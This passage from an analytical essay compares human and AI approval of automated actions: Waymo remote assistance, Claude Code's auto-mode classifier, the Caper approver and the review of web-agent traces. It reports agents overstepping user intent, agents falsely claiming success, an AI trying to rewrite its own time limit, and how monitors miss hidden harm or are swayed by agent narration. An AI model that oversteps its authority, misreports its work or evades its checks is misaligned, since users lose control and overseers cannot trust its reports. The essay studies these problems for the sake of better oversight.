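Texas law requires drivers to stop when a school bus displays its stop signals. On 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's preliminary document, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

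Three ordinary cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, without a crash. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence suggests that the assistant's answer led a correctly stopped car to move.

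The case does not explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year before Waymo issued a recall in December to fix the software of 3,067 vehicles. After the January incidents, the local radio station Talk 1370 reported a federal investigation of another pass, on 25 March.

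Senator Markey's office says that all the companies claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and that the wrong answer in Austin casts doubt on this. If an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as a Waymo car does in a video that the company cites. The doubt seems justified in particular when the car asks whether a bus is signalling because it is unsure, since it then has much less information with which to reject a wrong answer.

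The fallback plans also handle a missing answer better than a wrong one. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if an assistant fails to respond, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. Neither plan applies when an assistant mistakenly answers "No", because the answer arrives promptly over a working connection.

Nobody has yet explained publicly why the assistant got it wrong. The other cars driving past may have made the bus look as if it was not signalling. Or the assistant may have felt rushed, since Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time. Both explanations are guesses. Whatever the reason, Waymo could ask a second assistant before a car passes a school bus. The car would wait slightly longer, though, and the second assistant would be judging from the same video.

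A camera that tracks the assistant's gaze would probably not have prevented this mistake. The companies also try to keep assistants attentive in other ways. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, lets tired assistants leave the pool at once, and suspends the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they retrain. Tesla says its software detects inattention among remote operators. These measures reduce distraction, but an attentive assistant can still misread the video.

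### The developers' case for fewer drivers

The companies can reply that assistants' occasional errors matter less than those of ordinary drivers. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It attributes the safety benefit of its design to the absence of distraction, fatigue and impairment. The Tempe crash lends that argument some support, because the human monitor who was supposed to be the safeguard was watching television.

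If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a person watching it continuously. But it comes from Waymo, and it is weak evidence of how well the assistants do their job, because it covers the whole service and doesn't separate their contribution from the software's. It also counts only crashes with serious consequences, so it leaves out the illegal pass in Austin.

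To judge the assistants, an outsider would need to know how many answers they give and how many of those are wrong. One mistake in every 100 answers about school buses would be far more worrying than one in every 100,000. The senator asked how often cars request help and in which incidents assistance had played a part. Waymo said that requests per mile were falling but declined to answer either question in detail, saying that the information was commercially confidential. Aurora said only that the frequency varied, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that its figures could mislead.

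Waymo also points to a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its assistance centres and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it does not show that the assistants answer correctly.

An average response time can also hide long delays when many cars need help at once. During a power cut that disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, The Spokesman-Review reported. Some cars stood still for longer than usual, and residents shared pictures of them blocking junctions. If 1,000 cars each sent a question at the same moment, and all 70 assistants were available and took 20 seconds per answer, the last car would wait almost five minutes, unless the cars resolved some of the questions themselves.

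## Approving a coding agent's commands, by a person and by a second model

Coding agents develop software by editing files and running commands on a computer. Their users may face dozens or hundreds of questions a day, while the remote assistant in Austin had only one to answer, about one school bus. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally waited for its user's approval before each command or file change.

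*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode, in which a second AI model makes most of these approval decisions. This model is a classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic justified the change with evidence that people approve almost everything, including commands they should refuse.

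### What an approval prompt shows and hides

An approval prompt shows the text of a proposed action. For a file edit, that text is nearly all the user needs, because it shows what will change. The text of a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system, is much less informative, because the command can start other programs whose code the prompt does not show.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile defines what `clean` does. In one project it deletes a folder of files that the next build will recreate, while in another it also deletes the source code and its history. The approval prompt is the same in both projects, so the user can find out what the command will delete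 only by opening the Makefile.

The prompt also doesn't show how the agent made its choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs running on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt would have shown a plausible job name, but not that the agent had guessed or that the job might belong to a colleague.

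An approval prompt can appear without showing the harm a command would do. For `make clean`, P(shown) in the formula for preventing a harmful action may be close to zero.

### How users answer

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic suggests that many users approve the prompts by reflex. This is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many prompts.

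The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 deserved refusal. The lower approval rate for plans is stronger evidence, but it could have another cause. A user may reject a plan because she would rather solve the problem differently, and she seldom has such preferences about a command that lists files. Still, the lower rate does show that users say no when they have a view.

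Many users have also turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Often the rule covered every program in a common language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

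Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how Claude Code users' habits changed with experience, at a time when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

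Anthropic reads this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions were not about danger. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the five most common causes was a risky command, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

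The study also compares different people, not only the same people over time. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay and may have trusted it more from the start.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Usage figures cannot show how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic therefore ran a study in which it planted dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

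The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
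| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked each command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers would have made a poor backstop because they caught about 5% of what auto mode missed.

They also got worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

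The first example of the formula used an invented 0.5 for the chance of noticing a danger that is shown. Replacing it with 0.136 lowers the chance of prevention from about a third to about 9%.

The reliability of these numbers depends partly on who the testers were. They worked on code that was not theirs and would have lost nothing if a command deleted it, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment measured neither effect.

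Each session also contained only one planted command, so the target's rarity probably contributed to the misses. But the testers missed 86% of the planted commands, more than twice the share of targets that searchers missed in the baggage-screening task. The searchers only had to search, while the testers were also trying to write software.

The decline from 17% to 5% may reflect differences in who saw the dangerous prompt late. If the firm did not randomize when it appeared, people who had clicked quickly through earlier prompts may have been more likely to see it late.

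Then there is Anthropic's interest in the result. It makes the classifier, it commissioned the study, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for hours. Its article gives no figure for the harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (Anthropic does report a low rate of wrong blocks on other data, as described below.)

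I would therefore not expect exactly 13.6% from working programmers.

To match the classifier, though, they would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers caught, and the artificial setting seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### What developers report about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 working developers who use coding agents. Of these, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, yet 64 of the 105 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the less careful code reviewers, the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reading finished code carefully and reading commands carefully seem to be separate habits.

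The 61% includes anyone who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of request without checking, which is a low bar. Only 21% of respondents often did this for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% did for access to the internet or connected tools. Someone who checks every deletion but lets the agent look up documentation counts towards the 61%, even though that behaviour may be sensible.

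Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action more freely than other developers did. These results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that instructions do not prevent automation bias, though they do not show that awareness causes carelessness.

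Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful review, including destructive commands. The survey's explanation is that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey had no question about which commands people had allowed in advance through their settings. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most respondents would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

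### When asking less protects more

If attention runs out, a system that asks about every action may be less safe than one that asks about some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer judges the nth action correctly is

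r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of actions she can review before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. By the 45th her reliability has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can now run because the program allows it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions he had labelled by hand.

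| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that slip through at that share | Dangerous actions that slip through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two-thirds. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that he did not study real reviewers. The failure rates are also high because he chose hard cases, 83 of which he labelled as needing approval or a block. In ordinary work, most prompts concern harmless commands, so a program that could recognise those commands would spare the reviewer far more prompts.

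The experiment with the testers gives the model some support, because their performance fell as prompts accumulated. But the model's reviewer catches every dangerous command at first, whereas the testers caught about 17% even when they were fresh. Sending a reviewer like them fewer prompts would help, but most of the protection would have to come from whatever checks the other commands.

There may be no single right threshold. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles. As a pragmatic reviewer, it labeled 87 safe, and as a cautious one, only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real teams presumably also differ in how much risk they accept.

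### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude can read and search files without this check, and can do anything a user's narrow rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because developers normally keep earlier versions of them and can inspect and reverse the changes. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the creation of sub-agents.

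While auto mode is on, it ignores the very broad rules that many users had written, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. A default rule also blocks Claude from changing its own permission settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings files cannot switch auto mode on. These precautions are sensible, given that The AI Scientist tried to rewrite its own time limit.

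The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 harmless or routine actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions allowed |
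|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate, since nine misses out of 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. Anthropic also withholds what the agent's actions return, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an outsider may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if anything looks suspicious.

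Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was also given the agent's messages and the returned material, it did worse on the overstepping cases. When it was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had plainly requested, so it needs the user's messages to determine what the user authorised. Without the returned material, however, it cannot distinguish a job number the agent found by searching from one the agent made up.

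By default, the classifier treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because it did not match the request. An overworked reviewer could easily have missed the mismatch, since the request and the action both concerned access to the same account.

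When the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has not found an instruction that fixes this without doing more harm than good. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

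Delegation to a sub-agent needs a separate check because the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so whatever the orchestrator asked for looks authorised. The airline ticket example raised the same problem under Feng and colleagues' definition of a user. Auto mode therefore compares the task with the person's messages before the sub-agent starts, and can refuse the handover. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something it read caused it to deviate from the task. If the review finds a problem, auto mode keeps the results but attaches a warning to them. The warning goes to the orchestrator, not to the person, and only after the sub-agent has acted.

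After a single block, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

When a second model approves the routine commands, the person has to judge the difficult ones after a long stretch in which she may not have been watching, much like Bainbridge's operator, who takes over without knowing the plant's current state. But she also sees far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should deserve refusal, which ought to make the bad ones easier to notice. It is an open question which effect is stronger.

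### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

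Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but it is hard to interpret because of how the sessions were selected. Auto mode was optional at the time. If developers preferred manual approval when they worked on live systems, the manually approved sessions offered more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of what the approver did. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model, not a person, graded them.

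The flagging matters even more because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.096% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones we can't tell from the comparison which mode is safer overall.

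Two outside firms also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, built artificial attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could make the agent harm its user, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so that result is better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

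### Running the command before approving it

The classifier still has the approval prompt's limitation, because it evaluates `make clean` without information about what the Makefile will do. In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues proposed an approver called Caper that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it.

Caper keeps the agent's project in a sealed container, a part of the computer with no network access. Before each shell command, it saves a snapshot of the container. It then runs the command, holds back the output and records which files the command read or changed and whether it tried to connect to anything. Caper condenses this record, typically tens of kilobytes, into a short report. An AI model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and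 tells the agent why.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper against auto mode and several other systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or lost data. They built the second set, which contains 102 tasks in which a program does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program.

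| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmful commands blocked in hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper as the approver in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On the hidden-harm tasks, auto mode did little better than no approver. The other four systems that judged only text did no better, with harm occurring in 63% to 94% of the tasks.

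An approver that reads only the request and the command receives the same text for a dangerous task and its safe twin, so it cannot tell them apart. If it blocked 84% of the harmful commands, it would also block about 84% of the safe ones. Making it stricter raises both rates. When Caper's own approver could read the whole conversation but not the report, it cut harm to 17.6% and blocked 61.8% of the twins. A developer who got that many false alarms would soon look for a way to turn them off.

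When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins because it could not confirm that the prediction was right. With observed effects instead of predictions, false blocks fell to 1.0%.

When the approver saw only the command and the report of its effects, one of 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with eight when it also read the whole conversation. The numbers are small, but Anthropic's classifier also got worse when it could read more of the session. Extra context seems to give an approver more reasons to approve a command.

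Who judges a command's effects, and when, also matters. A system called YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to undo them. The agent undid at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

### Why the two results are compatible

Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment but only 3.9% of the harmful commands in the hidden-harm tasks, mostly because the evidence of danger was in different places. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous as written, so anyone who read the prompt had the evidence and just had to notice it. The experiment therefore effectively fixed the first factor of the formula at 1 and measured the second. In the hidden-harm tasks, the evidence was in a file that the approver did not see, which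 pushed the first factor close to zero for every approver that reads only text.

A person would do no better with the same prompt, though she could open the Makefile before answering. The classifier can take into account a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text was part of an action, but it cannot read a script that was already in the project.

Wu, Chen and colleagues got the low figure for auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent, so their results do not measure the product as Anthropic sells it. A better classifier might have recognised more of the harm in SABER. It would matter less for the twins, because no model can tell two identical texts apart.

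The hidden-harm tasks also don't show how often ordinary programs do such things. Wu, Chen and colleagues, who also designed Caper, built this behavior into the tasks, using 13 small projects. SABER is probably closer to everyday work, though its tasks were also chosen because something can go wrong. Inside Claude Code, with the same models, replacing auto mode with Caper reduced harm on SABER from 14.8% to 10.0%, a much smaller gain than on the hidden-harm tasks.

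Running a command before approving it works only if someone can undo the command. Caper can restore files in its container, but it cannot recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network. In the example of the flight to Lisbon, it would have no snapshot of the airline's systems to restore. Caper also handles only shell commands, and it adds about half a second to each one it allows, on top of the roughly three seconds the approver takes to decide.

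Caper gives its report to a model, but the typical report is under one kilobyte, short enough for a person to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest testing whether people review requests more closely when they can preview the effects. Their finding about developers who inspect diffs gives some reason to hope they would. But Anthropic's testers approved commands whose danger was already visible, so a preview may not help much when someone has answered 50 prompts and no longer reads them.

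## Checking a web agent's finished task from its own record

People who give a web agent a task often do something else while it works and look only at the result. They can then check the agent's answer and its trace, which is its record of the run. Whether they find a mistake depends on what the trace contains and on whether they check anything outside it.

Much of the evidence on this comes from *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source research system from Microsoft that browses websites, runs code and handles files for its user. An orchestrator writes a plan, which the user can edit and has to accept. The orchestrator hands each step to a sub-agent, such as one that controls the browser, and asks the user for help only if the other agents fail. The system requests approval for actions that its developers classed as irreversible, such as uploading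 a file. A model determines whether approval is needed for actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button.

One half of the screen lists the steps of the plan and briefly describes each action and the reason for it. When the agent finishes a step, these descriptions collapse into a summary, which the user can expand. The other half shows the live browser and stores screenshots at regular intervals. An icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot. At the end, the orchestrator adds a final answer.

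### Four visits to an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and their results are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on the company's own system.

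In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits a year. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

The calculation itself is simple:

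saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the older child + ticket for the younger child) − price of the passes

Suppose, using invented prices, that an adult pays $40, the five-year-old $30 and the two-year-old nothing, and the passes cost $250. The family would save $190. If the agent guessed $20 for the five-year-old instead of $30, the answer would be $150, which looks just as believable. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them went on to get the correct answer.

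The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. If residents paid $10 less for each paid ticket, the saving would drop from $190 to $70. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The agent's assumption that the family did not live in Washington was hard to spot because the aquarium's website shows resident prices only after a visitor ticks a box. The trace lists only the agent's actions, so it did not show that the agent had left the box empty. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. A user who carefully checked the museum answer therefore could not have relied on that check to judge the aquarium answer.

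The count of ten wrong attempts is lenient because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. They did not mark an attempt wrong for the residence assumption alone. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, so the question has no single right answer until someone chooses how to account for the variation. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation (the average, the maximum and weekend prices only).

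### Three items in the log, two in the cart

Another task in the first study was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant into an online shopping cart. Participants working with the agent did this correctly in eight of nine completed attempts. In the ninth, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

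The trace in the aquarium example left something out, but this one contained a false statement. Even a careful reader would not have found the error from the trace alone, but checking the cart would have revealed it immediately.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed, using published runs in which AI models handled simulated customer-service requests. A database recorded what had actually happened, such as whether a refund had gone through. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the facts. This suggests that having a second party who can check the facts greatly reduces false claims of success. However, the telecom tasks differed in other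 ways too, and Advani says that isolating the cause would take more settings of this kind.

A closing message can also be accurate even when the user's order is wrong. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents on websites, describes agents that found a correct replacement for an item but did not remove the old one. Such an agent could truthfully write, "I added the new item."

### Three ways to summarise a trace

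Participants in the first study found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter views of it.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation view justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had fulfilled, and below them the assumptions it had made.

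The second study tested these views on finished tasks. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, decided whether each answer was correct, and they could open the full trace. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
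| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The specification looks much better than the flowchart, but the gap on wrong answers is only six judgements, and differences between the tasks may explain it. Each view had its own three tasks, so nobody tried the same task with different views. With the flowchart, people had to realise that a link to a dog genome was not the most recent one in May 2020. With the specification, they had to notice that three of the five gyms listed as near a museum in West Virginia did not belong.

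People also spent longer on the specification and opened the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation view. One participant found the specification so confusing that they mainly had to check the whole run instead. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the extra checking it prompted, which a busy user at home might skip.

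The runs came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which was already old when the study appeared. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, and different ones, so the runs are little evidence of how often a current agent is wrong. The findings about people are likely to stay relevant longer, because they concern how people judged an answer once they had it.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

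Six of the 12 participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This was probably true, but it was weak evidence that the answer was right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable process should then raise her estimate that the answer is right from 60% to only 64%. A flowchart makes the problem worse because it shows the parts of the process that right and wrong answers share and leaves out the details in which they differ.

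AI models that check other agents' work make a similar mistake. Advani asked five models to judge the customer-service runs and measured how well they separated false claims of success from true ones. The best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the models had the task's full requirements. They tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models as judges of computer-use agents, describes a run in which the judging model gave more weight to the agent's narration than to the screen, which never showed a command the task required.

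A reviewer who only retraces the agent's steps also cannot find what the agent missed. In the second study, one task was to find gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York that offer classes before 7 a.m. The agent answered that there were none, but there were three. A user could open every screenshot, confirm that none showed a suitable gym, and still wrongly accept the answer, because the missing gyms were on pages the agent had never opened or in parts of pages it had not read. In the formula for preventing a harmful action, P(shown) is zero for a source that does not appear in the trace.

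Wrong inclusions are easier to catch than omissions. The user who received five gyms in West Virginia could check each one against the requirements. To find an omission, she would have to do the search she had delegated. One participant complained that people "can only validate by the path they go through", and another, in the third study, said it was possible to check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete.

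### Faster checks that found no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. When a user clicked on a requirement or an assumption, the interface highlighted the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace. A green tick meant that a requirement was fulfilled, a red cross that it was contradicted, and a yellow question mark that the agent had not found the information for it.

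Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The runs came from the newer GPT-5. The researchers balanced the order of both tasks and interfaces, though they had been unable to balance task order in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

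| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed the error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. People who found an error needed 41 seconds less with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives roughly −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

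The small rise in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the original trace or the new interface. The whole gain came from right answers, two of which people mistakenly rejected with the original trace and none with the new interface.

The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain, so the study did not show that the interface makes no difference. The interval for speed includes zero. The time comparison also covers only the errors that participants found, and those found with one interface may have been harder than those found with the other. The interval for confidence just excludes zero, but it is based on 11 missed errors per interface, and some participants missed more than one.

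A small study can still establish that a problem exists. The participants were experienced users who knew their job was to judge the answers, and half of the answers were wrong, yet they missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones. I expect people at home would miss more.

The most worrying result, if it holds up, seems to be that users can become more confident about answers they have misjudged. A user who still had doubts about a fare might check the airline's page before paying. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so the interface displayed a tick if the agent falsely reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. People may not notice their attention slipping. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026),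 whose main experiment concerned flawed code, found in preliminary interviews that users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight.

### Watching the agent on manipulative websites

So far, the user has returned to a finished task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who watch while the agent works. The researchers built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design (dark patterns), such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and oversaw OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

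Participants watched a recorded video of Operator at work. They could pause the video but could not take over the browser. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing Operator for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, which seems to include the ties.) But part of the improvement came from the agent itself, since Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations in an earlier test without people. People overseeing it avoided those 11 in 91% to 100% of cases. Results were much more mixed for the other five, where Operator had stopped to ask its user.

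| Manipulation on which Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

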